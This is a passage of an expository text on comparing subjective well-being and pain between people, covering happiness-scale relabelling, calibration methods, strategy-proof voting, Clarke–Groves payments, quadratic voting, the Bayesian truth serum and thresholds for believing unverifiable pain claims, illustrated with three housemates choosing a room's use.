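Memories do matter, because they affect what people later feel and do. Ann may dread her next appointment for months, or skip it and leave a tumour undetected. But dread is itself a feeling, so we can add it to the felt total without treating her memory as a measure of the original pain. The idea that the order of events can matter in its own right is harder to dismiss. Many people would choose a holiday that starts badly and ends well over one with the same moments in reverse. If well-being consists in satisfied preferences, that choice counts even if both holidays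 contain exactly the same feelings, whereas if it consists in feelings, the order matters only when it changes how something feels.

The felt total is also much harder to obtain. To add up Ben's minutes, we need a rating of 8 to mean twice as much pain as a 4, a 0 to mean no pain, and Ben to use the numbers the same way throughout. Persson, who denies that pains have numerical intensities, would reject the sum. Asking Ben for an overall rating avoids these requirements because he does the adding up himself, but people apparently do this badly.

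### Relabelling the scale

Many surveys offer only a few answers, such as "not too happy", "pretty happy" and "very happy", and researchers number these as if the steps between them were equal. *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales* (Bond and Lang, 2019) argues that such data almost never show which of two groups is happier on average. Suppose, for example, that 100 people in each of two towns answer such a question.

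| | Not too happy | Pretty happy | Very happy | Average if answers count 0, 50, 100 | Average if answers count 0, 80, 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norton | 20 | 40 | 40 | 60 | 72 |
| Sutton | 10 | 70 | 20 | 55 | 76 |

Norton is happier if "pretty happy" is halfway up the scale, and Sutton is happier if it is four fifths of the way up. The order of the answers is the same in both cases, and we can't tell from the survey which numbers are right.

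The reversal is possible because Norton has more people than Sutton at both ends of the scale. Kaiser and Vendrik respond to this kind of argument in *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research* (2020). In later work, they trace reversals to influences that push people up in one part of the scale and down in another. If Norton had at least as large a share as Sutton answering "pretty happy" or better, and a larger share answering "very happy", no relabelling that kept the answers in order could put Sutton ahead.

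Bond and Lang's argument also applies to differences in happiness among people who give the same answer. If Sutton's "very happy" people are ecstatic and Norton's are barely happy enough to choose that answer, Sutton could have the higher average even when Norton leads in every category. Economists often deal with this by assuming that happiness follows a bell curve in each group. Under that assumption, the ranking stays the same however the scale is stretched only if the two curves are equally wide.

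For example, suppose happiness follows a bell curve in two groups, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 in the first, and a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 1.5 in the second. The first group has the higher average. Replacing each person's happiness *h* with *e<sup>h</sup>* keeps everyone in the same order, but a group with mean μ and standard deviation σ now has an average of *e*<sup>μ + σ²/2</sup>. That is *e*<sup>1.5</sup>, or about 4.5, for the first group and *e*<sup>1.925</sup>, or about 6.9, for the second, so the second group now has the higher average. Bond and Lang examined nine prominent areas of happiness research, and the data did not meet the conditions for ranking groups without assuming a particular curve.

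One reply is to compare medians instead of averages. Relabelling the answers can't change which group's middle person is happier, as long as it keeps everyone in order. In the example, the middle person in both towns is "pretty happy", so we can't tell from the medians which town is happier unless the survey offers finer answers. The median is also of little use to anyone who wants to add up feelings, because making the happiest tenth of a town much happier would raise the total without changing the median.

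A more promising reply is that the relabellings needed to reverse a result may be far-fetched. In *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025) measure how uneven the steps on a scale are by dividing the standard deviation of the step sizes by its maximum possible value. This ratio, *C*, is 0 if all the steps are equal and 1 if a single step covers the whole scale. On a scale from 0 to 10, a *C* of 0.1 could mean that one step is about twice as large as each of the other nine.

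They then estimated *C* in four ways, using 1,268 people in the UK:

- They told half the sample to treat the life-satisfaction scale as having equal steps, and compared the answers with everyone else's. This gave a *C* of 0.105.
- They asked people to rate how tall they were from 0 to 10, and later asked for their height in feet and inches. *C* was 0.111.
- The same test for weight gave 0.151.
- They asked people to draw their own use of the scale with sliders. About 42 per cent indicated equal steps, and the average *C* was 0.105.

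The methods gave different results for which steps were larger, but all of them suggested that the steps were fairly even. In the example of the two towns, Sutton overtakes Norton only if "pretty happy" is worth more than 66.7, which requires a *C* above a third. A third is more than twice the highest estimate, although the estimates come from scales with eleven answers, not three. The first and last tests depend on how well people understand their own use of numbers, and the test that used height did not measure a feeling. Still, at least one of four such different methods would probably have detected a very uneven scale.

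Kaiser and Lepinteur also reproduced the results of 73 papers on well-being from leading economics journals, with more than 28,000 estimates. In their 2026 revision, they report that some relabelling can reverse the direction of about 60 per cent of the results if any spacing is allowed, but only about 25 per cent if the spacing must be plausible. Precisely estimated results are much less likely to reverse. In the 2025 version, they found almost no plausible reversals among the papers' main estimates that were statistically significant at the 5 per cent level.

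We can be much less sure of the sizes of effects than of their direction. We can be confident that unemployment makes people less satisfied and that income makes them more satisfied, but the estimated income needed to make up for losing a job varies substantially even if the steps on the rating scale are only mildly uneven. This is a problem for adding up feelings, because the sizes matter. The choice between music and the workshop depends on whether Ben gains more than Cara loses, and knowing that he gains and she loses doesn't settle it.

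### Ratings and later actions

Kaiser and Oswald tested whether people's satisfaction ratings in one year predicted "get-me-out-of-here actions" by the next: moving house, leaving a partner, changing jobs and going to hospital. They used surveys that had followed tens of thousands of people in Germany, Britain and Australia for 20 to 34 years. People with lower ratings were more likely to take each action, and the relationship was close to a straight line, though less so for leaving a partner.

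A single rating also predicted these actions better than a set of economic and social facts, including income, education and marital status, in nine of twelve comparisons. The margins were mostly small. For example, in models that also accounted for fixed differences between individuals, the rating explained 17.7 per cent of the variation in moving house in Britain, and the economic and social facts explained 17.3 per cent. Even so, random answers could not have produced this pattern, so the ratings must carry information about something that matters to the people who gave them.

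But ratings can predict people's actions without being comparable between people. Kaiser and Oswald's stricter analyses compare each person with their own average, so they show that Ben is more likely to leave a job when he rates it lower than he usually does. Comparing his actions with Ann's wouldn't help either, because making all his feelings stronger or weaker by the same proportion wouldn't change his choices. Their ratings and actions could match perfectly even if he felt everything a tenth as strongly as she does.

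The straight lines don't fully establish the shape of the reporting function either. They relate ratings to the chance of leaving, which may not rise in proportion to dissatisfaction. Suppose someone's dissatisfaction rises from 1 to 2 to 3, and both the drop in their rating and their chance of leaving grow with its square, as 1, 4 and 9. The graph will still be straight. It would be a coincidence for the two curves to match in housing, jobs and health in three countries, so the evidence supports fairly even steps. It has much less bearing on whether those steps are the same size for everyone.

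In Oxford Sparks' *Feelings 'ratings' are highly predictive of future behaviour*, Kaiser suggests examining whether the link between satisfaction and action differs between men and women or age groups. A difference would be hard to interpret, because one group might use the scale differently or put up with more before leaving.

### Rating the same thing

If Ann and Cara both rate something that is the same for each of them, any difference between their answers should come from how they use the scale. The political scientist Gary King and colleagues developed this idea in 2004 with *anchoring vignettes*, short descriptions of imaginary people. Suppose Ann and Cara both rate themselves at 50, but Ann rates a man with a bad back and a loving family at 40, and Cara rates him at 60. Ann puts herself above the man and Cara puts herself below him, so Ann seems to be better off.

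King's team asked people in Mexico and China how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them. The Chinese respondents reported having more say, although only Mexico had competitive national elections. The ranking reversed when the team compared these answers with how the respondents rated imaginary people described in vignettes. About 40 per cent of the Chinese respondents rated their own say below that of a man who couldn't vote and felt that no one in government cared about his problem.

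This works only if everyone pictures the imaginary person in the same way and rates him by the standards they apply to themselves. The economist Angus Deaton doubted both assumptions. Someone who has never had a bad back may be unable to imagine one, and people fill in missing details from their own lives. If Cara assumes that the man is as rich as she is, she and Ann are rating different men. Deaton also proposed checking whether people give themselves the same rating they would give an imaginary person in exactly their situation.

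In *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023) try to avoid these problems with *calibration questions* that need no empathy. They asked people to rate from 0 to 100 how dark a circle was, how curvy a line was and how large a region was on an imaginary map. The survey had nine such questions, nine vignettes and 33 questions about well-being. Their main analysis used answers from 3,358 American online workers who had passed quality checks.

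People who gave higher ratings to the pictures also tended to give higher ratings to their own lives, with a correlation of 0.12. This is weak, but it suggests that some people just favour higher numbers, since the darkness of a circle has nothing to do with how someone's life is going. The correlation was 0.39 for the vignettes, perhaps because their subject is closer to well-being or because people projected their own lives onto them.

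Leaving out errors in individual answers, we can write Benjamin and colleagues' model as

*r* = 60 + *a* + *b*(*w* − 60)

where *r* is the person's rating and *w* is the rating that the average respondent would give to the same state. The *shifter*, *a*, moves a person's ratings up or down, and the *stretcher*, *b*, spreads them out or squeezes them together around 60. The stretchers of 95 per cent of people lay between 0.4 and 1.6. For a state that the average respondent would rate at 80, someone with a stretcher of 1.6 and no shift writes 92, while someone with a stretcher of 0.4 writes 68.

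This could matter a lot for the spare room. Suppose nobody has a shift, and Ann's stretcher is 1, Ben's is 1.6 and Cara's is 0.4. We convert a rating to the common scale by dividing its distance from 60 by the person's stretcher.

| | Quiet room | Music room | Workshop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 50 | 30 | 30 |
| Ben | 22.5 | 85 | 53.75 |
| Cara | 25 | 10 | 35 |
| Sum | 97.5 | 125 | 118.75 |

Music still wins, but its lead over the workshop falls from 40 points to 6.25. If Cara's stretcher were 0.3 instead of 0.4, the workshop would win. Estimates for one person are too rough to distinguish 0.3 from 0.4, and dividing by a small number magnifies any error. Benjamin and colleagues therefore advise against correcting individual ratings and use their method only for averages and other statistics about many people.

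The method also assumes that people, on average, use the scale in the same way for well-being as for the calibration questions. Varied questions make it less likely that one misleading type will distort the result, but the correction then misses habits specific to rating happiness. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that habits common to all kinds of question account for about three fifths of the differences in scale use. As a check, they show that the correction brings people's ratings of their own height closer to their height in ordinary units. The Unjournal's *Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Well-Being* (2025), an evaluation of the study, praises the method but warns that adding calibration questions to surveys is costly.

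### Matching one sense to another

The psychologist Linda Bartoshuk ran into the same problem when she studied taste. People differ genetically in how they taste certain chemicals, so a solution that is intensely bitter to "supertasters" may have almost no taste for others. But when people rate a drink as "strong" or "very strong", they judge it against the strongest tastes they know. "Strong" therefore describes a more intense sensation for supertasters than for others, so comparing the two groups' ratings can hide a real difference between them or even make it appear reversed.

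Bartoshuk instead asked people to choose a tone that was as loud as a taste was strong. Supertasters chose much louder tones for the bitter solution than other people did. She also helped develop a scale whose top is the strongest imaginable sensation of any kind, so that people no longer judge tastes only against other tastes.

The method assumes that the groups hear alike. If supertasters also heard every sound as twice as loud, they would choose quieter tones, and the matches would understate how strongly they taste. The assumption is reasonable here, since there is no obvious reason for a gene for tasting bitterness to affect hearing. It is much harder to defend when comparing two people who may differ in how strongly they feel everything. If all Ben's sensations are a tenth as strong as Ann's, he will match a headache to the same sound as she does, because the headache and the sound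 are both weaker for him. The method therefore cannot detect a difference that is, in Jevons's words, "in a like ratio in all directions."

Calibration questions don't reveal such a difference either. Ben and Ann can give the same rating to the darkness of a circle, and both rate a good day at 80, even if his good days contain much less pleasure than hers. These methods can correct for how people use numbers, but they can't show whether the top of the scale stands for the same amount of feeling in everyone.

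### Do people use scales alike?

In *The Comparability of Subjective Scales*, the philosopher Michael Plant argues that a one-point change probably represents at least roughly the same amount of feeling for different people and at different times. People who answer a survey want others to understand them, but nobody has told them exactly what a 7 means, so they have to guess how others will use the scale. The obvious guess is that the steps are equal and that the ends stand for the most and least that people really feel. If everyone makes this guess, they will use the scale in the same way without discussing it, much as two friends who lose each other in a station may both head for the clock.

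But the friends soon find out whether they guessed right, while people who rate their happiness almost never do. Cara could reserve numbers above 50 for weddings all her life without anyone correcting her. People's stretchers also differ so much that it is hard to believe any two individuals use a scale in nearly the same way.

Plant's case is stronger for large groups. He accepts that some people may feel more strongly than others, but thinks evolution has probably kept human sensitivity within a fairly narrow range, and that the remaining differences will mostly cancel out in averages. *A Happy Probability* (2024) adds that ratings needn't measure amounts perfectly, as long as treating them as if they did makes no practical difference.

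Benjamin and colleagues' results partly support him. Age, income, education and the other characteristics they recorded explain only 7 per cent of the variation in shifters and 14 per cent of the variation in stretchers, so most differences in scale use lie within these groups. Correcting for scale use hardly changes the estimated links between life satisfaction and things such as income, marriage and unemployment. It does change several of the corresponding results for anxiety, apparently because groups use the scale similarly around 70, near the average rating for life satisfaction, but differently lower down, where the average for freedom from anxiety lies. Estimated inequality changes most, as the variance of well-being falls by more than half after they allow for both scale use and errors in individual answers.

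Rankings of countries seem less reliable. In 2014 Viola Angelini and colleagues used vignettes to correct the life satisfaction ratings of people aged 50 and over in ten European countries. Differences in how people used the rating scale explained a large part of the gaps between countries, and correcting for them changed the ranking significantly. Deaton's doubts apply especially here, because Danes and Italians may picture the same imaginary person quite differently.

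People may also change how they use a scale as their circumstances improve. Average ratings of life in the United States rose little in the second half of the 20th century, although people became much richer, and many researchers concluded that growth had not made them happier. Alberto Prati and Claudia Senik compare how people rated their lives at the time with how they later rated the same period. They conclude that Americans gradually raised the standard for each number, and that well-being rose substantially from the 1950s to the early 2000s. This correction relies on people's memories of how satisfied they were years earlier, and the colonoscopy patients' memories were unreliable soon after the procedure.

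## When people gain by exaggerating their feelings

People who rate their happiness for a survey usually gain nothing by lying, but the residents might, because their ratings decide what happens to the spare room. If they add up honest ratings, music wins with 170 points.

Ann prefers the quiet room, and she can get it by rating it 100 and everything else 0. Cara can get the workshop the same way. If both exaggerate, the workshop wins with 150, and Ben can respond by cutting his rating of it from 50 to 0.

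| Who exaggerates | Quiet room | Music room | Workshop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 96 | 170 | 130 |
| Ann | 146 | 140 | 100 |
| Cara | 50 | 130 | 180 |
| Ann and Cara | 100 | 100 | 150 |
| All three | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Once all three exaggerate, the ratings show which option each person likes best, but not how strongly they prefer it. Ben's true ratings put his favourite 50 points above his second choice and Cara's put hers 4 points above, but their exaggerated ratings make the two preferences look equally strong.

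The zero-one rule prevents people from stretching their range, but they can still lie about where an option falls within it. If everyone is honest, the rule selects the quiet room, with a total of 1.6 against 1.5 for the workshop. If Cara claims to dislike the quiet room as much as music, her score for it falls from 0.6 to 0, its total drops to 1, and the workshop wins.

Asking only for rankings doesn't remove the temptation to exaggerate either. With two points for a first place and one for a second, the workshop wins with 3.5 points. Ann is indifferent between the workshop and music, but if she claims to like the workshop least, all three options get 3 points. Breaking the tie by lot then gives her a one in three chance of the quiet room.

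### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

A rule is *strategy-proof* if nobody can ever gain by misreporting. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, and the economist Mark Satterthwaite two years later, proved that hardly any voting rules are strategy-proof. Their theorem covers rules that use people's rankings of three or more options to choose a single winner, allow any rankings, and don't involve chance. Conitzer and Walsh, in *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*, explain that every such rule has at least one of three defects: it has a dictator whose favourite always wins, it excludes some option however people vote, or it sometimes lets a person gain by misreporting.

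Ninjbat (2018), in *A Missing Proof of The Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem*, gives a short proof that a rule must have a dictator if it is strategy-proof and chooses any option that everybody ranks first.

Suppose music wins when Ann ranks it first and Ben and Cara both rank it last. Then music must win whenever Ann ranks it first. If Ben or Cara could make music lose by submitting a different ranking, they would gain by doing so, since they prefer every other option, and the rule would not be strategy-proof. If reordering the options below music made it lose, Ann would gain by submitting her old ranking instead. By a similar argument, every other option also wins whenever Ann ranks it first, so she is a dictator.

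We still have to show that somebody always has this power. A group is decisive if an option wins whenever all its members rank it first. The three residents together are decisive, and Ninjbat proves that every decisive group of two or more people contains a smaller decisive group. Suppose Ann and Ben are decisive together. Ann and Cara rank music first and the workshop last, while Ben ranks the workshop first and music last. The quiet room can't win, because under a strategy-proof rule of this kind the winner must be one of the two options that people rank first. If the workshop wins, it does so even though Ann and Cara both rank it last, so Ben is decisive alone. If music wins, we can change the rankings one at a time until Ben and Cara both put music last. Any change that stopped music winning would have given someone a reason to lie, so music still wins and Ann is decisive alone.

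The residents' original rule uses ratings, not rankings, but Gibbard derived the theorem from a more general result about games that also covers ratings. Unless one person decides the result alone or only two results are possible, someone's best answer will sometimes depend on what the others write.

The theorem does not apply to a choice between two options. If the residents had already ruled out the quiet room, nobody could gain by lying in a majority vote between music and the workshop.

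It also doesn't apply if everyone's preferences are known to fit a line from quiet to noisy, as they would if Ann came to prefer the workshop to music. Choosing the middle resident's favourite is then strategy-proof. Ann could change the result only by pretending that her favourite was noisier than the workshop, and that would get her the music room, which she likes less. But a group can't make its members' preferences fit a line. Conitzer and Walsh point out that rejecting ballots that don't fit only forces some people to lie.

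The original theorem doesn't cover rules that use chance, but Gibbard (1978), in *Straightforwardness of Game Forms with Lotteries as Outcomes*, found that every strategy-proof rule that does so amounts to a lottery among rules under which only one person's vote counts or only two options can win. The residents could, for example, draw a name from a hat and give that person their favourite. Nobody would have a reason to lie, but Cara's slight preference for the workshop would be as likely to decide the matter as Ben's strong preference for music.

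Finally, the theorem shows that opportunities to gain by lying exist, but not that people can find them. Some elections repeatedly eliminate the option with the fewest first places and transfer its votes to those voters' next choices. In 1991 John Bartholdi and James Orlin proved that working out how to manipulate this rule can be computationally very hard. That might protect an election with dozens of candidates, but in a vote on three options Ann can check all six rankings by hand. Where manipulation is possible but difficult, it also favours well-informed people over those who write down what they want.

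### Paying for the loss one causes

Payments can remove the reward for exaggeration. The theorem assumes that people could have any preferences at all, so it no longer applies with payments, since everyone can be expected to prefer a smaller bill. In the early 1970s the economists Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves developed a method that charges people for the effect of their own reports.

If the residents' ratings are read as euros, having music instead of the quiet room is worth €100 to Ben. The option with the highest total wins, and each resident pays an amount equal to the loss their presence causes the others. Without Ben, Ann and Cara would choose the quiet room, which is worth a combined €96 to them. Music is worth only €70 to them, so Ben pays €26.

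| | Best total for the other two alone | What music is worth to the other two | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 140 | 140 | 0 |
| Ben | 96 | 70 | 26 |
| Cara | 130 | 130 | 0 |

If Ann now writes 100, 0 and 0, she gets the quiet room. That room is worth €46 to Ben and Cara together, and music is worth €140 to them, so they lose €94. Ann would pay that €94 for a room that is really worth only €20 more to her than music. Cara's exaggeration would cost her €50 and gain her €10.

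The method also leaves Ben worse off if he tells the lie that raised the problem of verification, writing 100 for music when it is really worth 55 to him. If he lies, he gets music and pays €26, which leaves him with €29. If he tells the truth, the workshop wins by 130 to 125, and he pays €16 for something worth €50 to him, which leaves him with €34.

To see why honesty always works, write *v*(*x*) for what option *x* is really worth to a person, *R*(*x*) for the total the others report for it, and *B* for the highest total the others could get without that person. If *x* wins, the person pays *B* − *R*(*x*) and is left with

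*v*(*x*) − (*B* − *R*(*x*)) = *v*(*x*) + *R*(*x*) − *B*

A person's own report does not affect *B* or any option's *R*, so they do best when the option with the highest *v* + *R* wins. The method selects that option if they report *v* truthfully. This holds even if the others lie.

But it protects only against people who lie on their own. Suppose Ann and Cara agree that they both prefer quiet to music, and each writes 100, 0 and 0. The quiet room gets 200 and music 100. Without Ann, quiet and music would tie at 100, so the others lose nothing because of her, and she pays nothing. The same is true of Cara, who would have paid €80 if she had told this lie alone.

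To keep everyone honest, the residents have to send the €26 Ben pays out of the house, for example to a charity none of them cares about. If they split it between Ann and Cara, the people he inconvenienced, each would get €13, and Ann could gain by exaggerating. She could write 100 for the quiet room and leave her other ratings unchanged. Music would still win, by 170 to 146, but Ben's bill would rise to €76 and Ann's share to €38.

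Economists have proved that no method based only on people's reports can guarantee all four of these things together: choosing the option with the greatest total value, making honesty everyone's best policy, covering the costs exactly, and leaving nobody worse off for taking part. Krajbich and colleagues (2009) explain this result in *Using Neural Measures of Economic Value to Solve the Public Goods Free-Rider Problem*.

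The amounts also depend partly on wealth, as willingness to pay always does. If Ben can't spare €26, he may have to understate how much he wants music.

### Quadratic voting

Under quadratic voting, people buy votes, and each extra vote on a question costs more than the last. One vote costs 1 unit, two cost 4 in total, three cost 9, and *n* votes cost *n*².

Suppose the choice is between music and the workshop. Music is worth €50 more to Ben, the workshop is worth €10 more to Cara, and Ann doesn't mind. Buying *n* votes costs *n*² euros, and people can buy fractions of votes. Ben and Cara both believe that each vote they buy has a 10 per cent chance of changing the result, so a vote is worth €5 to Ben and €1 to Cara. Ben does best by buying 2.5 votes, where 5*n* − *n*² is highest, and Cara does best by buying half a vote. Ben buys five times as many votes as Cara because getting his choice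 is worth five times as much to him.

The rising price is necessary for this result. If every vote cost €2, Ben would buy as many as he could afford and Cara would buy none, so the number of votes each bought would show only who valued a vote at more than €2.

In general, someone who would gain *G* and believes each vote has a chance *p* of deciding the matter buys *pG*/2 votes. Votes are therefore proportional to gains only if everyone has the same *p*. If Cara thinks each of her votes has a 50 per cent chance of deciding the matter, she buys 2.5, the same number as Ben. People can also cheat by working together. Ten votes cost one person €100, but ten friends can buy one each for €10 in total.

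To stop rich people buying more influence, a group can give everyone the same number of credits to spend across several questions, but the votes then no longer show who has more at stake overall. Say the residents each have 100 credits for two questions, the use of the room and whether to get a dog. The first is worth 40 points to Ben and the second 30. Someone who spends all their credits, and thinks a vote equally likely to matter on either question, does best by buying votes in proportion to their stakes. Ben therefore buys 8 votes on the room for 64 credits and 6 on the dog for 36. Cara, whose stakes are only 4 and 3 points, buys the same numbers of votes. Fixed credits are a normalisation, rather like equal variance, because they make the squares of each person's votes add up to the same number.

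Cavaillé, Chen and Van der Straeten (2024), in *Who cares?*, tested whether such votes show how much people care about political issues. They randomly assigned 3,551 Americans to express their views on ten policies in one of three ways. Some used a scale from strong opposition to strong support, some used that scale and also rated each issue's personal importance, and some bought votes with 100 credits. The researchers then told everyone they had been entered in a lottery for $100 and asked how much of the prize they would give to a campaign group for or against gun control or immigration. Four months later, some participants could also write to their senators about bills on abortion and the minimum wage.

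People who expressed stronger views were more likely to act on them under all three methods, but quadratic votes best distinguished those who acted from those who didn't. Many people who reported strong support for gun control on the ordinary scale gave nothing to the cause, and when they had to buy votes, they tended to buy fewer than those who donated. In the follow-up tasks, the link between answers and actions was at least twice as strong for votes as for the ordinary scale. Rating importance helped less consistently, though the follow-up was too small to establish that votes were better than importance ratings.

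Quarfoot and colleagues (2017), in *Quadratic voting in the wild*, earlier found preliminary evidence that quadratic votes measure the views of highly motivated people more clearly than ordinary scales do. But the method is more demanding. In the experiment by Cavaillé and colleagues, 6 per cent of those who had to buy votes dropped out, compared with 1 per cent of the others.

These surveys give no direct evidence about exaggeration for gain, because the votes didn't decide any policy. But they suggest that a limited budget makes people sort out what they care about, instead of giving the strongest answer to every question. Cavaillé and colleagues also warn that two people who each buy three votes may not care equally. The donations can't show whether they do, just as people's later actions couldn't show whether equal ratings of satisfaction meant equal satisfaction.

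### Prelec's truth serum

In 2004 the psychologist and economist Drazen Prelec proposed a way to reward honest answers that nobody can check. In his *Bayesian truth serum*, people answer a multiple-choice question and predict how others will answer it. They earn more for answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted.

It works because people treat their own feelings as evidence about other people's. Suppose that half of all streets are sensitive, meaning that 80 per cent of people there mind hearing drums in the evening, and on the other half only 20 per cent do. Nobody knows which kind of street they live on. Those who mind will think there is an 80 per cent chance that they live on a sensitive street, so they expect 68 per cent of their neighbours to mind (0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 20). Those who don't mind expect only 32 per cent to.

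An answer's score is the logarithm of a ratio, the share of people who gave it divided by the geometric mean of the shares people predicted. On a sensitive street, 80 per cent say they mind, but the mean prediction for that answer is about 58 per cent, so "I mind" scores ln(0.80/0.58), or about 0.3. "I don't mind" scores about −0.6. On the other kind of street, the two answers swap scores. Someone who minds can therefore expect to score about 0.13 on average for saying so and −0.43 for denying it. A second payment rewards accurate predictions.

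The method rewards answers that are more common than people predicted, so unusual feelings can score as well as common ones. But it assumes that everyone starts with the same beliefs about how feelings vary, and that people who feel the same draw the same conclusions about others. It also needs a large group. Honesty is a person's best strategy only if the others are honest too. If everybody on the street said the opposite of what they felt, and predicted the answers accordingly, their scores would be just as high.

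Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, tested the method mainly by asking people which items they recognised. Some of the items didn't exist, and people whose pay depended on their scores claimed to recognise fewer of those. So the payments can reduce false claims, although recognising an item is simpler than judging the strength of a feeling.

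Three residents are too few for the serum, and the payment would have to be worth more to Ann than what she could gain by lying about the room. Even if everyone answered honestly, the problem of comparing their answers would remain.

### Using brain signals to reward honesty

A group could also check people's reports against something that is hard to fake. The check doesn't have to be very reliable. Suppose a scanner is right 60 per cent of the time about whether a person places a high or low value on something, and the group charges the person €20 when the scanner's result and the report disagree. An honest person pays in 40 per cent of cases and a liar in 60 per cent, so lying costs €4 more on average, which is enough to deter anyone who would gain less than that by lying.

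Krajbich and colleagues used this idea in a 2009 experiment where people had a reason to understate a value instead of exaggerating it. Groups of 5 to 25 people had to decide whether to fund a shared good costing $5 per member. If people who report higher values pay more, each member is tempted to report a low value and let the others pay.

Ten people took part, one at a time, in a brain scanner. In each of 50 rounds, the researchers told them what the good was worth to them, either $0 to $2 or $8 to $10. They then reported a high or low value. Later, a program used the scans to guess whether the value they had seen was high or low. The group funded the good if the reported values exceeded its cost, and people paid a higher tax if their report disagreed with the program's guess.

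The program was right 56 per cent of the time, with a standard error of 4 points, so it was not clearly better than tossing a coin. Yet people were almost always honest. They reported a high value in 99.5 per cent of the rounds in which they had one, and falsely reported one in only 3.5 per cent of the others. The groups achieved 93 per cent of the benefit possible if everyone's values had been known, while the best method without a scanner would in theory have achieved 23 per cent.

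The participants' honesty depended on what they believed about the scanner. The researchers had told them that the program was right about 60 per cent of the time in an earlier experiment, and the participants' average guess for this one was 64 per cent. They got no feedback that might have changed that guess. Someone with a high value earns more by being honest only if the program is right more than 55 per cent of the time, and its actual accuracy was barely above that. The researchers had also explained, with worked examples, that telling the truth would earn the most money. The experiment shows that people will respond to such an incentive when they understand and trust it, but it is weak evidence that a scanner can catch liars.

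Krajbich, Camerer and Rangel (2017), in *Exploring the scope of neurometrically informed mechanism design*, later found that the method still worked with many more possible values and reports, and even though most participants disliked risk and losses. Rangel has imagined scanning a random sample of people instead of holding a vote on a new highway, according to a Caltech article.

This method would be much harder to use for a highway or a music room. In the experiment, the researchers chose the values themselves, so they could train the program on which scans went with high values and check its guesses. Nobody knows the correct value for how much Ben would enjoy the drums. If the researchers trained the program on his own reports, they would be relying on the statements they wanted to check.

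Brain activity may also differ when people think about public projects. Khaw, Grab and colleagues (2015), in *The Measurement of Subjective Value and Its Relation to Contingent Valuation*, found that the values people stated for environmental proposals did not correlate with activity in brain areas involved in valuing things. In some participants, they correlated instead with activity in a region associated with cognitive control. A program trained to recognise a valuable prize from brain scans might therefore not work when someone is thinking about a cleaner river.

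Even a very accurate program of this kind would not show whether one person's feelings were stronger than another's. In the 2009 experiment, the program learned from each person's own scans, so a guess of "high" meant high for that person. The researchers could add up different people's values only because they had assigned those values in dollars.

### What an incentive cannot reveal

Suppose Ben feels everything a tenth as strongly as Ann and Cara do. Music gives him a tenth of the pleasure they would expect from his report, but losing €26 also hurts him only a tenth as much, so music is still worth €100 to him. Under Clarke and Groves's method, he honestly writes 0, 100 and 50, pays €26 and gets his music room, even though the quiet room would produce the most feeling.

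No change to the payments would expose the difference, because larger fines and rewards would also affect him only a tenth as much. Payments can stop Ben from claiming that music is worth €100 to him when it is worth €55, but the residents still have to decide how much feeling each of his euros represents.

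## Judging claims of pain and distress that cannot be checked

The residents could use payments to keep one another honest, but a hospital can hardly fine patients for saying they hurt. When a patient asks for pain relief, the nurse has only the request and a few outward signs to go on, and must give the drug or refuse it. Officials face a similar choice when someone claims a disability benefit for back pain that no X-ray explains, as does a manager when an employee says a colleague's joke hurt them.

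Whoever decides can make two mistakes, disbelieving a true claim or crediting a false one. Let *D* be the harm of disbelieving a true claim and *F* the harm of crediting a false one, each compared with what the right decision would have led to. If *p* is the probability that the claim is true, rejecting it has an expected harm of *pD* and accepting it has an expected harm of (1 − *p*)*F*. Accepting is better when *pD* > (1 − *p*)*F*, which we can rearrange as

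*p* > *F*/(*F* + *D*)

If disbelieving a true claim is as harmful as believing a false one, the threshold for believing a claim is a 50 per cent chance that it is true. If disbelieving a true claim is nine times as harmful, the threshold falls to 10 per cent.

### Accepting a claim that is probably false

Suppose the residents have chosen the music room, and Ann says that drumming after nine in the evening gives her migraines. She has never mentioned migraines before, and Ben knows she wanted a quiet room, so he thinks there is only a 30 per cent chance that she is telling the truth. A migraine would harm her by 50 points, and stopping at nine would harm him by 5. If she is lying and he stops, the net harm is 5 points. If she is telling the truth and he carries on, the net harm is 45, because he gains 5 points from the extra drumming. Ben should therefore stop if the chance that she is telling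 the truth is above 5/(5 + 45), or 10 per cent. At 30 per cent, the expected harm is 3.5 points if he stops and 13.5 if he carries on, so he should stop even though he thinks she is probably lying.

Ben can put his sticks away while still thinking that Ann made the migraines up.

The calculation requires him to compare his feelings with Ann's. If one of his points stands for four times as much feeling as one of hers, he loses the equivalent of 20 of her points by stopping, the threshold rises to 40 per cent, and he should carry on. The calculation also treats her claim as simply true or false. Ann might lose 3 points to a real headache and call it a migraine. Her pain would then be genuine but too mild to justify stopping.

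The threshold depends on what the person wants as well as what they say they feel. The harms below are invented, but they show how much the threshold can vary.

| Claim and request | Harm of rejecting it if true | Harm of accepting it if false | Accept if the probability of truth is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| A patient in severe pain wants one dose of a painkiller | 10 | 1 | 9% |
| The same patient wants a month's supply of opioids | 10 | 10 | 50% |
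| A claimant with back pain wants a disability benefit | 30 | 10 | 25% |
| An employee hurt by a joke wants an apology | 4 | 1 | 20% |
| The same employee wants the colleague dismissed | 4 | 36 | 90% |

A general rule to believe everyone, or to believe nobody without proof, ignores these differences.

### How well observers judge pain

Prkachin, Solomon and Ross reviewed 40 years of research in *Underestimation of Pain by Health-Care Providers* and found that health professionals tend to rate patients' pain lower than the patients do. *Differences in acute pain perception between patients and physicians* covered 77 emergency department patients. Physicians rated the pain lower than the patient did in 70 per cent of cases and higher in 17 per cent. The average rating was 7.0 from patients and 6.3 from physicians.

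A gap like this doesn't prove that the physicians disbelieved anyone, because the two groups may use the pain scale differently. *Medical education and distrust modulate the response of insular-cingulate network* describes a popular theory that daily contact with terrible injuries changes what staff count as extreme pain. A doctor's 6 and a patient's 7 could then stand for the same pain. Patients' own ratings may also be too low. Some people quoted in *How and Why Patient Concerns Influence Pain Reporting* said they understated their pain because they thought they tolerated it better than others or expected the doctor not to believe them.

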